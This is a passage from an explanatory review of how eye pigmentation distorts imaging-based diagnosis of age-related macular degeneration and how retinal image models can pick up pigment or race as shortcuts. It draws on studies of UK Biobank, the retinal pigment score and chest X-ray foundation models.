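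The main obstacle is sample size. At Wong and colleagues' pooled rates for African populations, researchers would need to examine about 14,000 people to find 1,000 with early AMD, and about 360,000 to find 1,000 with late AMD. A study of late disease would therefore have to recruit patients through eye clinics and choose comparison participants from the same communities, so that the effects of unequal access to care are not mistaken for effects of genes or pigment.

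## How pigment changes images of the eye

Images used to diagnose AMD are formed by light that has passed through pigmented tissue. Two eyes with identical drusen but different pigmentation can therefore look different in photographs, and one may be diagnosed with AMD while the other is not. Pigment will then correlate with recorded AMD even if it has no effect on the disease.

### Lesions against a dark background

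A colour fundus camera sends a flash through the pupil and records the light that comes back. The retina is nearly transparent, so most of the background colour comes from melanin in the RPE and choroid and from blood in the choroid. In a lightly pigmented eye, the larger choroidal vessels show through. In *Blue-light reflectance imaging for identification and margin delineation* (2026), two researchers classed a fundus as lightly pigmented if they could see choroidal vessels and as normally pigmented if they could not.

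Drusen look pale because they scatter light back towards the camera. A druse lies behind the RPE but in front of the choroid, so how much it stands out depends on which of these layers holds the extra pigment. In the following invented example, the druse scatters back 50 units of light and lets through 70 per cent of the light from behind it. Contrast is the difference in brightness between the druse and the background, divided by the brightness of the background.

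| Eye | Druse | Background | Difference | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light choroid | 120 | 100 | 20 | 20% |
| Darker choroid | 99 | 70 | 29 | 41% |
| Light choroid, darker RPE | 60 | 50 | 10 | 20% |

A darker choroid dims the background more than the druse, so the druse stands out more. A darker RPE dims both by the same proportion, so the contrast stays the same, but the difference in brightness shrinks and may be lost in the photograph's grain. Because pigment varies mainly in the choroid, drusen should usually be easier to see in dark eyes, which fits the suggestion that Rajesh and colleagues cite. But dark fundi reflect less light, so poor exposure can cancel this advantage.

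Dark lesions, by contrast, should be harder to see in dark eyes. *An Automated Detection System for Microaneurysms* (2016) deals with the tiny swellings of blood vessels that are the first visible sign of diabetic eye disease. Software finds these red dots partly by their contrast with the background, which varies with pigment, pupil size, uneven lighting, cataract and the camera. Clumps of RPE pigment pose a similar problem in AMD. A grader could therefore find too many drusen and too few pigment clumps in the same dark eye, and an AMD score that combines the two signs could be too high or too low.

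### False diagnoses of AMD in dark eyes

The clearest evidence that pigment affects diagnosis comes from a genetic study that used software in place of human graders. In *Chances and challenges of machine learning-based disease classification in genetic association studies*, Guenther, Brandl and colleagues (2020) used a published neural network to classify UK Biobank photographs, which labelled 3,544 people of European ancestry as having AMD and 44,521 as free of it. Comparing the two groups' genomes gave two clear signals, one at the well-known *ARMS2/HTRA1* region and one at rs12913832, the eye-colour variant in *HERC2*. Each copy of the A allele, which goes with brown eyes, appeared to raise the odds of AMD by 26 per cent.

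The researchers then used an ophthalmologist's grades of 4,001 photographs from 2,013 participants to estimate how often the software was wrong. Among eyes without AMD, the software wrongly reported the disease in 3.0 per cent of those with two A alleles, 1.9 per cent of those with one and 1.2 per cent of those with none. When they allowed the error rate to vary with genotype, the odds ratio for the A allele fell from 1.26 to 1.03 and was no longer significant. The association with *ARMS2/HTRA1* remained after the same correction.

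A small difference in the false-positive rate can have a large effect because most eyes are healthy. Suppose that 5 per cent of eyes have AMD regardless of genotype, and that the software detects 64.5 per cent of those cases, its estimated overall detection rate.

| Per 10,000 eyes | Two A alleles (brown) | No A alleles (blue) |
|---|---|---|
| Eyes with AMD | 500 | 500 |
| Correctly detected | 323 | 323 |
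| Healthy eyes wrongly classified | 285 | 114 |
| Recorded as AMD | 608 | 437 |

The records would show 39 per cent more AMD in the brown-eyed group, although the true rates are identical.

Photographs from people with two A alleles were also darker, with an average grey level of 46.4, compared with 53.6 for people with none. UK Biobank staff did not use drops to widen the pupils. Guenther and colleagues suggest that less light entered dark eyes during photography and that the software made more mistakes on the resulting images. Greater contrast between drusen and a dark background could also have contributed, for example by making harmless pale spots easier to see.

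The *HERC2* variant could still have a modest effect on AMD in either direction, because the reported significance level implies a confidence interval of roughly 0.85 to 1.25 around the corrected odds ratio. The ophthalmologist also worked from the same photographs as the software, so if dark backgrounds affect human graders too, the correction would not remove that error.

Most of the larger genetic studies of AMD relied on doctors' diagnoses, so they may not share this software's errors. Gorman and colleagues' estimate of how much darker eyes protect against AMD would be too low if doctors overdiagnosed AMD in dark eyes, and too high if they tended to miss it.

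### RPE thickness on OCT

OCT avoids some of the problems of colour because it maps the depth from which light returns. But melanin still affects the images by reflecting and scattering the scanning light. This makes the RPE appear as a bright band and can blur the neighbouring Bruch's membrane and photoreceptor tips.

The measured thickness of that band therefore depends on both the height of the cells and how they reflect light. Julian and colleagues cite zebrafish experiments in which the amount of RPE melanin changed both the band's thickness and its brightness. In their 2025 study, they used the band's thickness in UK Biobank scans as an indirect measure of RPE melanin and compared it with other pigmentation traits.

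Among 26,590 participants, the average thickness was 24.7 micrometres. Thickness had almost no correlation with the retinal pigment score (RPS) for fundus colour (Kendall's tau was −0.02, on a scale from −1 to 1). It did not correlate significantly with hair or skin colour across the whole sample, but it did differ between people who described their skin as brown or black and those with fair or olive skin. About 94 per cent of participants were white, so the overall correlation could easily miss a difference confined to the darkest groups.

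The genetic results show that pigment affects the measurement. Of the 21 variants independently associated with thickness, several lie in or near pigment genes, including *TYR*, the gene for tyrosinase, and *OCA2*. Each G allele at the *HERC2* variant was associated with a band 0.13 standard deviations thicker, or about a third of a micrometre, judging by the spread of measurements. OCT cannot resolve such a small distance in one eye, but averaging over thousands of people can reveal it.

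Comparing these results with those for the RPS shows that the allele that lightens the fundus is associated with a thicker band at *TYR* and *HERC2*, but a thinner one at rs1800407 in *OCA2*. Band thickness is therefore not a simple measure of melanin. Variants near *CFH*, a major AMD risk gene, also affect thickness. A difference between two groups in measured RPE thickness could therefore come from pigment, early disease or something else about the cells.

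Pigment should interfere most with images of the tissue behind it. A 2023 study of premature babies, *Ocular Pigmentation Impact on Retinal Versus Choroidal Optical Coherence Tomography Imaging*, found no association between fundus pigmentation and the chance of seeing all the retinal layers. In babies with dark fundi, however, the odds of seeing the boundary between the choroid and the white of the eye fell by 22 per cent with each additional week of age at the scan, with no such decline in babies with lighter fundi. Results from premature babies are a poor guide to imaging in 75-year-olds, but these are consistent with melanin blocking the view of the deepest layers while leaving the retina visible.

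### Melanin in autofluorescence measurements

Researchers often measure macular pigment by autofluorescence imaging, which records the glow of lipofuscin in the RPE. Macular pigment absorbs some of the incoming blue light, so it dims the glow at the centre of the macula. Researchers estimate the amount of pigment by comparing the glow at the centre with the glow in a surrounding ring, where there is little macular pigment.

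The usual method takes one image with blue light, often at 488 nanometres, and another with green light, often at 514. Macular pigment absorbs the blue much more strongly. Lipofuscin is unevenly distributed, but if its glow has the same spatial pattern under both colours, the comparison cancels it out:

```
measured density = log10[ (R1 / C1) × (C2 / R2) ] / (K1 - K2)
```

C and R are the brightness of the glow at the centre and in the ring, and 1 and 2 stand for blue and green light. K is how strongly macular pigment absorbs each colour. Density is on a logarithmic scale, where 0.3 means the pigment absorbs about half the light at the wavelength it absorbs most strongly.

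Melanin in the RPE also absorbs more blue than green. Let *m* be the extra melanin density at the centre compared with the ring, and let *k* be how strongly melanin absorbs each colour. Putting melanin into the same calculation gives:

```
measured density = true density + m × (k1 - k2) / (K1 - K2)
```

RPE melanin becomes denser towards the macula, so *m* is usually positive and the method overestimates macular pigment. Sharifzadeh cites Delori's estimate that the error averages about 0.07 density units. An eye with a true density of 0.40 would be measured as 0.47. The error could also change with age as melanin declines, which would look like a change in macular pigment.

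Sharifzadeh proposes adding a third image at a longer wavelength, which macular pigment hardly absorbs but melanin still does. The third image gives an estimate of *m*, which the researcher can use to calculate melanin's effect at the shorter wavelengths and subtract it. The correction requires knowing accurately how melanin's absorption changes with wavelength, and it assumes that lipofuscin glows in the same pattern at the third wavelength. The 2026 paper is a theoretical analysis without new measurements from patients, so it doesn't show how well the correction works in practice.

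Sharifzadeh warns that the error could distort comparisons between people with different pigmentation. This concern may be limited, because the total amount of melanin cancels out in the formula, leaving only the difference between the centre and the ring. The melanin that varies most between the eyes of Black and white people is also in the choroid, behind the source of the glow. A dark-eyed person's macular pigment reading need not be less accurate than anyone else's, unless the extra melanin is concentrated at the centre of the macula.

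### How the retinal pigment score works

Researchers who want to correct for fundus colour need to measure it. Race is a poor substitute, and many sets of retinal photographs do not record it anyway. Fewer than 20 per cent of public retinal datasets include characteristics such as age, sex or ethnicity, according to a review that Rajesh and colleagues cite. Their RPS uses only the photograph, in six steps:

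1. AutoMorph, a published set of deep-learning models for retinal photographs, rejects images of poor quality.
2. AutoMorph outlines the blood vessels and the optic disc, the pale spot where the optic nerve leaves the eye. The program removes these areas with a small margin around them, along with the black border of the photograph.
3. The program takes the median red, green and blue values of the remaining pixels. Small bright or dark spots have little effect on a median.
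4. It converts this colour to CIELAB, a standard system with one number for lightness (L), one for the balance between green and red (*a*), and one for the balance between blue and yellow (*b*).
5. It drops L, because lightness depends heavily on the flash and the pupil.
6. It reduces *a* and *b* to one number by principal component analysis, which finds the straight line along which the photographs differ most. The position of an eye's colour along that line is its score.

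The final step amounts to a weighted sum:

```
RPS = u × (a - average a) + v × (b - average b)
```

The weights *u* and *v* give the direction of the line. In UK Biobank, the line captured 90 per cent of the variation in *a* and *b*, so using one number instead of two lost little information. A higher score means a darker fundus. A score of zero is the average for the photographs used to fit the line and has no biological meaning.

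The quality filter removed about 45% of the UK Biobank photographs, leaving 74,851 of 135,592 photographs and 44,320 of 68,504 people. Errors in outlining the vessels and disc matter less. When Rajesh and colleagues deliberately enlarged or shrank the outlines in a sample from five ethnic groups, the scores hardly changed.

Dropping lightness made the scores of a person's two eyes agree better, which suggests that much of the variation in lightness was noise. But melanin darkens an image as well as changing its hue, so dropping lightness also discards some real information. Two fundi with the same hue but different darkness get the same score, even though they may look quite different to a grader or diagnostic software.

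Dropping L doesn't fully remove the effect of lighting either, as the CIELAB formulas show:

```
a = 500 × [ (X/Xn)^(1/3) - (Y/Yn)^(1/3) ]
b = 200 × [ (Y/Yn)^(1/3) - (Z/Zn)^(1/3) ]
```

X, Y and Z measure the light in three overlapping parts of the spectrum, and Xn, Yn and Zn are their values for a white reference. If an eye receives half as much light, X, Y and Z halve. Each cube root then falls to 79 per cent of its former value, and so do *a* and *b*. An underexposed photograph can therefore get a different score from a well-exposed photograph of the same eye.

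### Tests of the score

Rajesh and colleagues tested reliability on 27 eyes from 24 patients, photographing each eye twice with the same model of camera. The intraclass correlation, which is the share of variation due to differences between eyes rather than between repeat photographs, was 0.92 (confidence interval 0.83 to 0.96). This is a good result, but the sample was small and the test does not show whether different cameras would give similar results. Between the right and left eyes of 30,407 UK Biobank participants, the correlation was 0.79. Real differences between a person's eyes may partly explain why it was not higher. Staff also photographed the right eye first, and the flash may have narrowed the left pupil.

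Genetic evidence is a more direct test of whether the score measures pigment than reliability alone, since a consistent error would also repeat. Of the 20 genetic regions associated with the score, earlier studies had linked 17 to hair, skin or iris colour. Three of the genes involved are known causes of albinism.

The researchers then checked 17 of the 20 variants in 4,273 people from EPIC-Norfolk, an English health study that used a different camera. The other three were unavailable or failed quality checks. All 17 had effects in the same direction as before, and eight remained significant after correction for the number of tests. The effect sizes in the two studies had a correlation of 0.99.

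A cruder measure of colour is also associated with pigment genes. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *iGWAS*, took the average red, green and blue values of a patch at the centre of each photograph. They found 34 genetic regions associated with these values in white British participants in UK Biobank. Earlier studies had linked 13 of these regions to hair, eye or skin colour, a smaller proportion than for the RPS, perhaps because the cruder measure includes lightness and does not remove blood vessels. Both studies used the same cohort, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

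Most of these genes also darken the iris, which weakens the genetic evidence. If a dark iris changes the exposure of the photograph, as Guenther and colleagues suspect, a gene could affect the score without changing the fundus. One of the three regions with no earlier link to pigment contains *PDE3A*, a gene associated with twisted retinal arteries. Rajesh and colleagues suggest that the three regions may be specific to retinal pigmentation, but the *PDE3A* signal could also come from blood vessels that affect the background colour.

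Despite its name, the score probably measures the choroid more than the retina. Julian and colleagues interpret it this way because melanin is much denser in the choroid than in the RPE, and *Genetic insights into foveal morphology and its associations with pigmentation* (2025), which also used the score, gives the same interpretation. The near-zero correlation with RPE thickness is consistent with this. Adjusting for the RPS therefore accounts for the background colour behind drusen, but not for melanin in the cells that AMD damages.

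Rajesh and colleagues also scored photographs from Tanzania, Australia and China, using the line they had fitted to UK Biobank so that all the scores were on one scale.

| Photographs | People | Median score | Middle half of scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK Biobank | 44,320 | −0.8 | −9.9 to 10.4 |
| Tanzanian | 348 | 40.2 | 36.4 to 44.9 |
| Indigenous Australian | 439 | 27.9 | 18.7 to 35.2 |
| Chinese | 1,431 | 29.8 | 21.9 to 35.4 |

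The differences are in the expected direction, but the photographs compared in the table were also taken with different equipment and procedures. Staff in Tanzania used drops to widen the pupils, while those in Britain and Australia did not. The Chinese photographs came from hospitals that used several kinds of camera.

### Ethnic groups and the claim in the title

Rajesh and colleagues claim in the full title of their RPS paper that the score "shows ethnicity is not biology". Their main evidence is that scores overlap widely between ethnic groups in UK Biobank. They conclude that no one could determine a person's ethnicity from the score alone.

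How much the groups overlap depends on how researchers measure the gap between them. Rajesh and colleagues found a gap of 1.15 standard deviations between Black and white participants after adjusting for reported skin and hair colour. That figure applies to Black and white people who report the same skin and hair colour. Few do, so it is not the total difference between the groups.

The same model gives a rough idea of how much adjusting for skin and hair color reduces the difference between the groups. Scores were 0.83 standard deviations higher for black skin than for very fair skin, and 0.53 higher for black hair than for blond hair. Added to the coefficient of 1.15 for Black ethnicity, these give a predicted difference of about 2.5 standard deviations between a Black participant with black skin and black hair and a white participant with very fair skin and blond hair. The average difference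 between the groups must be smaller, because most white participants do not have both very fair skin and blond hair, but it could be well above 1.15.

If scores in both groups follow bell curves with the same spread, and the group averages differ by 1.15 standard deviations, a randomly chosen person from the darker group will have a darker fundus than a randomly chosen person from the lighter group 79 per cent of the time. With a gap of 2.5 standard deviations, the figure is 96 per cent. Ethnicity would be a rough guide to fundus pigment in the first case and a fairly good one in the second, but it would not measure a person's pigment in either case.

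In a later London study, Olvera-Barrios, Shakespeare and colleagues (2025) calculated scores for 188,858 visits to a diabetic eye screening programme. Non-white groups scored 0.9 to 1.2 standard deviations higher than white groups, without adjustment for skin or hair colour. These figures are not directly comparable with those from UK Biobank. Differences between groups add more to the standard deviation in a more mixed population, so the same gap in colour equals fewer standard deviations.

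The results show that ethnicity is a poor substitute for measuring pigment. Pigment varies widely within each group, and a dataset with many ethnic groups could still contain few very dark fundi. *The Retinal Pigment Score*, a post by the researchers for a wider audience, makes a more careful argument than the title, describing ethnicity as partly a social construct that cannot capture continuous traits.

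The title's broader claim does not follow from the overlap. Men and women overlap in height, even though sex is connected with biology. Ethnicity still predicted fundus colour after the researchers adjusted for skin and hair colour, so it carried some information about the eye that those traits did not. The score also measures only fundus colour, which could not have revealed, for example, that the AMD risk allele at *CFH* had a much weaker effect on African haplotypes than on European ones.

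That genetic result concerns ancestry, which ethnicity reflects imperfectly. Ethnicity correlates with some biological traits, but it is not a measurement of biology.

### Cameras, eye shape and disease

Scores from different datasets are comparable only if researchers fit them to the same scale, and even then the cameras may record colour differently because each manufacturer uses its own light source, sensor and colour processing. Rajesh and colleagues hope to standardise the score using raw sensor values. Photographing the same people with several cameras would show how much of the difference between, say, the Tanzanian and British medians comes from the equipment.

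Most of the UK Biobank participants used to develop the score were white, so the line that defines it follows the way mainly white participants' fundi vary. A different line might distinguish better between very dark fundi. In EPIC-Norfolk, 99.7 per cent of participants were white, and the genetic analyses included only people of European ancestry.

The quality filter could add to this problem if it rejects more photographs of dark eyes. The quality check in the software that Guenther and colleagues used made errors that varied with genotype. Among photographs that the ophthalmologist considered ungradable, it accepted 54.5 per cent of those from people with two A alleles at *HERC2* and 38.8 per cent of those from people with none. AutoMorph may behave differently, but rejection rates by pigment and ethnic group would be worth reporting.

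Factors other than the amount of melanin also affect the score. Highly short-sighted people scored slightly lower than people with normal focus, probably because their longer eyes spread the pigment over a larger area. Overall, scores rose slightly with age even though RPE melanin declines, possibly because the lens yellows and changes the colour of the photograph. The age trend in white participants was the opposite of that in Black and Asian participants, so a single adjustment for age may not suit everyone.

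Little is known about how disease affects the score. The Tanzanian and Australian samples included only eyes with mild or no diabetic retinopathy, and the Chinese sample included only normal photographs. In the London screening programme, where Olvera-Barrios and colleagues used the score to check diagnostic software, eyes with sight-threatening diabetic disease scored 0.06 to 0.16 standard deviations lower than eyes without retinopathy. The difference is small, but it could mean that disease changes the score.

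AMD could have a larger effect. A few drusen should hardly change the median colour, but geographic atrophy destroys patches of RPE and exposes the tissue behind them, and bleeding from wet AMD can darken a wide area. Researchers who study pigment as a cause of AMD should therefore score photographs taken before the disease began. If none exist, the patient's unaffected eye could be an approximate substitute.

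## How an image model learns pigment or ancestry

During training, a diagnostic image model computes a probability of disease for each photograph. A program compares that probability with the doctor's label and adjusts the numbers inside the model to make the errors smaller. Nobody specifies which parts of the photograph to use. Drusen help reduce the errors because they tend to appear in photographs labelled "AMD", and background colour also helps if light and dark fundi are given that label at different rates.

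### Why training rewards a group signal

Bayes' rule shows how much a group signal can help. It gives the odds of a disease after someone has looked at the evidence:

```
posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio
```

The prior odds are the odds of AMD in a person's group before anyone examines the photograph. The likelihood ratio is how many times more common the visible signs are in eyes with AMD than in eyes without it.

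In MESA, 5.4 per cent of white and 2.4 per cent of Black participants had AMD. Suppose one photograph from each group shows the same signs, which have a likelihood ratio of 20 for AMD.

| Group | Prior probability | Prior odds | Posterior odds | Posterior probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 5.4% | 0.057 | 1.14 | 53% |
| Black | 2.4% | 0.025 | 0.49 | 33% |

A model with no information about the group would have to give both photographs the same probability. If the groups were equal in size, the average prevalence would be 3.9 per cent and that probability would be 45 per cent, too low for the white participant and too high for the Black one. Training penalises both errors, so a model that can infer the group from the photograph will score better than one that cannot.

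If a clinic refers everyone with a probability above 50 per cent, the model that uses the group will refer the white participant and not the Black one, although their lesions look the same. To reach the cut-off, the signs must have a likelihood ratio of 17.5 for a white participant and 41 for a Black participant.

The calculation assumes the signs are equally informative in both groups. This is doubtful for clumps of RPE pigment, which are probably harder to see in a dark fundus.

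A group signal is also easy to learn. The multiplication in Bayes' rule becomes addition on a logarithmic scale, and many models end by adding up weighted features, so they can use the group by adding a constant to the log odds, 0.84 in this example, whenever the background is light. Drusen are much harder to recognise because they vary in size, shape and position and can resemble harmless spots.

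### Differences created by data collection

The link between group and disease can be much stronger in a training set than in any population. Suppose 40 per cent of the light fundus photographs show AMD but 5 per cent of the dark ones do, because the diseased and healthy photographs came from different clinics. The same weak signs of AMD, with a likelihood ratio of 5, then lead to very different probabilities of disease for light and dark photographs.

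| Background | Prior probability | Prior odds | Posterior odds | Posterior probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light fundus | 40% | 0.667 | 3.33 | 77% |
| Dark fundus | 5% | 0.053 | 0.26 | 21% |

Using background colour also reduces a model's error much more in the skewed training set. Developers often measure error by log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct label. For a model that has learned nothing about lesions, with two groups of equal size, using group membership reduces the average loss by about 2 per cent at the MESA rates. In the skewed training set, the reduction is 18 per cent.

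Suppose a screening programme adopts the model, and 5 per cent of participants' eyes have AMD regardless of fundus colour. The next table groups the eyes by how clearly they show signs of the disease. The frequencies are invented.

| Visible signs | Share of eyes with AMD | Share of eyes without AMD | Model's probability, light fundus | Model's probability, dark fundus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 50% | 1% | 97% | 72% |
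| Doubtful | 30% | 6% | 77% | 21% |
| None | 20% | 93% | 13% | 1% |

At a cut-off of 50 per cent, the model refers light fundi with clear or doubtful signs, but dark fundi only when the signs are clear. It therefore misses more disease in dark fundi, detecting 50 per cent of AMD compared with 80 per cent in light fundi. It also raises more false alarms in light fundi, wrongly referring 7 per cent of healthy ones compared with 1 per cent of healthy dark fundi.

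The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), a common measure of accuracy, would not reveal that a model adds a constant to the score of every light fundus. AUROC is the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen diseased image higher than a randomly chosen healthy one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The added constant doesn't change the ranking among light fundi, so the AUROC within each group stays the same. *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues, 2026) found this pattern in chest X-ray models, whose false-positive rates often differed by race at a shared cut-off although their AUROCs did not differ significantly.

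A model that uses a real difference in base rates between groups gives probabilities that are right on average wherever the same difference holds. If the difference came from how the data were collected, the probabilities are wrong for images from other sources. Labels taken from medical records can combine real differences with ones created by data collection, because a group that has fewer eye examinations will have fewer recorded cases whatever its true rate. A real difference may also not apply at a particular clinic, where patients may be older than the general population or may have come because their sight was failing.

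Testing a model on photographs held back from its own dataset will not expose a shortcut based on ethnicity. *Beyond Predictive Fairness* (2026) divides 90,595 photographs from EyePACS, a collection graded for diabetic eye disease, into training, validation and test sets with the same mix of ethnicity and disease grade. This makes the sets comparable, but it also keeps any link between ethnicity and disease in all three, so a shortcut that works in training will also work in testing.

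EyePACS at least records ethnicity, which many other collections do not, so developers can calculate the base rate in each group. *Are Traditional Deep Learning Model Approaches as Effective* (2025) uses six open datasets of retinal photographs, each from a single country (India, France, China or Spain) and none with detailed demographic information. If a developer combined a French dataset with many diseased eyes and an Indian one with few, fundus colour and the camera used would both predict the diagnosis, and the developer would have no ethnicity records to check the model against.

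### Race in images that do not show skin colour

A model can use a signal of group membership only if the image contains one. Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, showed that many kinds of medical image do. They trained models to predict patients' self-reported race, a task that radiologists generally thought impossible. The AUROC was 0.91 to 0.98 on chest X-rays from hospitals that had not supplied the training images, 0.87 to 0.96 on chest CT scans, and 0.81 on mammograms.

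The researchers then looked for an explanation. Body-mass index alone predicted race with an AUROC of 0.55, and diagnoses with at most 0.61. Age, sex, diagnosis and body build together reached only about 0.65. Clipping the brightest parts of the X-rays, to remove information about bone density, made little difference. In most cases, a ninth of an image was almost as informative as the whole. The models also performed well on images filtered until radiologists could not tell they were X-rays.

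Skin pigment does not show on a chest X-ray, so the models must have used something else that correlates with race. Gichoya and colleagues could not identify it. They thought local imaging practices were an unlikely explanation because the models also worked at other hospitals.

Later work gives more weight to how the images are taken. *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* (2026) cites evidence that technical settings, such as the direction in which X-rays pass through the chest, contribute substantially to race prediction. A study of heart MRI, *An investigation into the causes of race bias* (2025), found that models predicting race responded most strongly to areas outside the heart, including fat under the skin and image artefacts, and remained accurate after the researchers removed the heart from the images. Some of the signal may therefore come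 from the scanner or body composition, and little from the organ being examined.

Pigment in the eye is an obvious source of information about race. *Association of Biomarker-Based Artificial Intelligence with Risk of Racial Bias* (Coyner, Singh and colleagues, 2023) tested whether removing it was enough to stop a model from predicting race. The researchers used 4,095 retinal photographs of 245 premature babies, whose parents reported their race as Black (94) or white (151). Doctors had taken the photographs to screen for retinopathy of prematurity, a disease of the retinal blood vessels. Software traced the larger vessels to make grey maps without the coloured background. The researchers then trained models to predict race from either the photographs or the maps.

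The models scored 0.999 on colour photographs and 0.938 on grey vessel maps, measured by the area under the precision-recall curve, where 1 is perfect. The score for vessel maps rose to 0.995 when the researchers combined the maps from each baby. The models could still learn to distinguish the groups even after the researchers removed differences in brightness between the traced vessels and made every vessel the same width.

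This does not prove that Black and white babies have different blood vessels. Tracing software finds vessels by their contrast with the background, so it may miss more of the fine ones in a dark fundus. Pigment would then affect which vessels appeared on the map, even though the map had no colour.

Retinal photographs of adults also contain information about ethnicity. In *Predicting Systemic Health Features from Retinal Fundus Images*, Khan, Perera and colleagues (2022) trained a model to distinguish "Caucasian" from other patients, using 1,277 photographs from 760 people with diabetes, and reported an AUROC of 0.93. They divided the photographs at random rather than by patient, so one of a person's eyes could be in the training set and the other in the test set, which could have inflated the AUROC.

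These experiments suggest that removing pigment alone may not remove a shortcut. When group and diagnosis are linked in the training data, training rewards a model for using any feature that reveals the group. If a developer removes colour but 40 per cent of one group and 5 per cent of the other are still labelled "AMD", the model can use vessel patterns or the marks of a particular camera instead. Removing colour should work better when the problem is colour itself, for example if the model misclassifies underexposed photographs of healthy eyes as diseased.

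### Encoding and reliance

Gichoya, Coyner and Khan, with their colleagues, each trained models to predict race or ethnicity from images. Their results show that the images contain this information, but not that a model trained to diagnose disease would keep or use it. A diagnostic model encodes race if race can be predicted from its internal features, the numbers it computes from an image before reaching a diagnosis. It relies on race if changing that information would change its diagnosis.

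To test whether a diagnostic model encodes race, researchers train a probe, a small separate model, to predict race from the diagnostic model's features. A successful probe does not show that the model relies on race, just as a doctor may notice a patient's accent without letting it affect the diagnosis. The features may have encoded race before the model was trained to diagnose disease. *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* reports that earlier studies found that models trained to detect a single disease on chest X-rays encoded race about as strongly as a network trained only on everyday photographs. That network was never trained on diagnoses, so it cannot have learned race as a shortcut to one. The comparison suggests that training on the disease added little, if anything, to the encoding.

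Gichoya and colleagues went further than their evidence when they wrote that models appear to use race to produce different health outcomes. They cited earlier reports of unequal accuracy but did not test whether removing race from a diagnostic model would change its diagnoses. They also note that their own study established no new disparities.

In *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied six foundation models. These are large networks, trained on many images, that developers can then adapt to particular tasks. The researchers measured how well the features that the models computed from 230,697 chest X-rays encoded 24 patient characteristics. For each characteristic, they subtracted the part of the features that a linear equation could predict from it. They then retrained a simple classifier to detect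 findings such as pneumonia and measured how far its AUROC fell.

| Characteristic | How well the features encode it (AUROC) | Fall in diagnostic AUROC after removal |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 0.942 | Less than 0.001 |
| Race (Black or white) | 0.83 | 0.0015 |
| Heart failure | 0.774 | 0.018 |

The models encoded sex and race more strongly than heart failure, but removing information about heart failure reduced their performance much more. Across all the characteristics and findings, how strongly a characteristic was statistically linked to a finding explained about half of the variation in how much performance fell. This fits the base-rate argument that a signal is worth using to the extent that it predicts the label. However, heart failure itself changes a chest X-ray, so models that rely on it are partly relying on real signs of disease.

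Kim and colleagues' small figure for race is weaker evidence than it looks. The subtraction removed only information that a linear equation could capture, and a more flexible probe could still identify race with an AUROC of 0.91. AUROC also measures overall ranking, and a group signal can change who passes a cut-off while hardly changing that ranking.

Kim and colleagues also found an average AUROC gap of 0.069 between racial groups, far larger than the effect of removing race. They link the gap to differences in how common the findings were in each group. Lotfinia and colleagues used X-rays from the same hospital and found no significant racial difference in AUROC. They point out that chance alone will produce a gap between the best and worst of several groups, so part of the 0.069 may be noise.

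Askari and Golnari (2026), in *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure*, measured errors at a cut-off instead. They removed the linear traces of age, sex and race together from two chest X-ray models, then compared how often a classifier called diseased patients healthy. With the first model, this error was more common in patients under 40 than in the largest age group, but the gap fell from 16.7 to 5.4 percentage points after the removal. The error was also more common in Black patients than in white patients. That gap fell from 9.5 to 4.4 points, but the change was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. With the second model, the racial gap fell only from 10.6 to 9.6 points.

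The classifiers therefore seem to have relied on features related to age. The results for race are inconclusive, partly because a flexible probe could still detect some racial information in both models. This evidence all comes from chest X-rays, which pigment does not affect. In a fundus photograph, a model could rely on pigment without relying on race itself. Because pigment varies widely within each ethnic group, a comparison of racial groups could miss this reliance.

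### An AMD classifier and the *HERC2* variant

Researchers can use genes to study pigment without racial labels. In the study described in the previous section, Guenther and colleagues found that an AMD classifier gave more false positives in Europeans with the brown-eye *HERC2* allele, A. Those errors made the allele look like a risk factor for AMD in their genetic analysis.

The classifier combined the results of several neural networks to grade AMD on a detailed severity scale. Its developers had no graded UK Biobank photographs to train it on. Guenther and colleagues applied it to photographs of 68,400 people. It classified 10,128 people as ungradable in both eyes, 4,870 as having AMD and 53,402 as free of it.

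An ophthalmologist checked the classifier on 829 people with very high genetic risk, 828 with very low genetic risk and 356 others who had reported having AMD. The researchers chose these groups instead of a random sample, which would have included few people with AMD. The ophthalmologist found AMD in 448 eyes, and the classifier detected it in 325 of them (73 per cent). The classifier also reported AMD in 138 of the 2,452 eyes that the ophthalmologist considered free of it.

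A simple "light means diseased" rule would produce an error in the opposite direction. The researchers used a separate study to check that A is the darker allele, and found that 14 per cent of people with two A alleles had light eyes, compared with 97 per cent of people with none.

The more likely cause is underexposure, which the researchers suspect in photographs of dark-eyed people. A classifier trained mainly on brighter images could misread dark, noisy ones. The study did not test this, for example by brightening the photographs and running the classifier again.

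The odds ratio for the A allele depended on what the researchers assumed about the errors.

| Assumption | Odds ratio for AMD per A allele |
|---|---|
| The classifier makes no errors | 1.26 |
| Error rates are unrelated to the *HERC2* variant | 1.34 |
| Error rates vary with the *HERC2* variant | 1.03 |

The middle row shows how an ordinary correction can make an estimate less accurate. Errors unrelated to a gene usually make its effect look smaller, so correcting for them increases the estimate. Here the errors had created the apparent effect, and the correction made it larger.

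Classification errors can also hide a real association. One variant near *CFH*, already known to affect AMD risk, appeared to have no effect (odds ratio 1.00) when the researchers used the classifier's results without correction. When they allowed the error rate to vary with the variant, the odds ratio rose to 1.15, which was only just significant.

The exact false-positive rates are less certain than the pattern. The rates in the previous section, from 1.2 to 3.0 per cent, come from a fitted trend in which each A allele multiplies the odds of a false positive by about 1.56. Only 1,337 people were in both the genetic analysis and the sample the ophthalmologist graded. Because A accounts for 23 per cent of gene copies, about 70 of these people would have two A alleles, too few to measure a rate of 3 per cent directly.

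The people in that sample may also have been unusually hard to classify. Of the 822 whom the ophthalmologist considered free of AMD, the classifier labelled 72, or 9 per cent, as having it. It gave that label to only 7.4 per cent of everyone in the genetic analysis, including true cases, so its false-positive rate in the whole group must have been lower. The researchers' model allowed for age, but people who report an eye disease may differ in other ways. The ophthalmologist and the classifier also used different grading scales, so some of the "false positives" may reflect different thresholds for early AMD.

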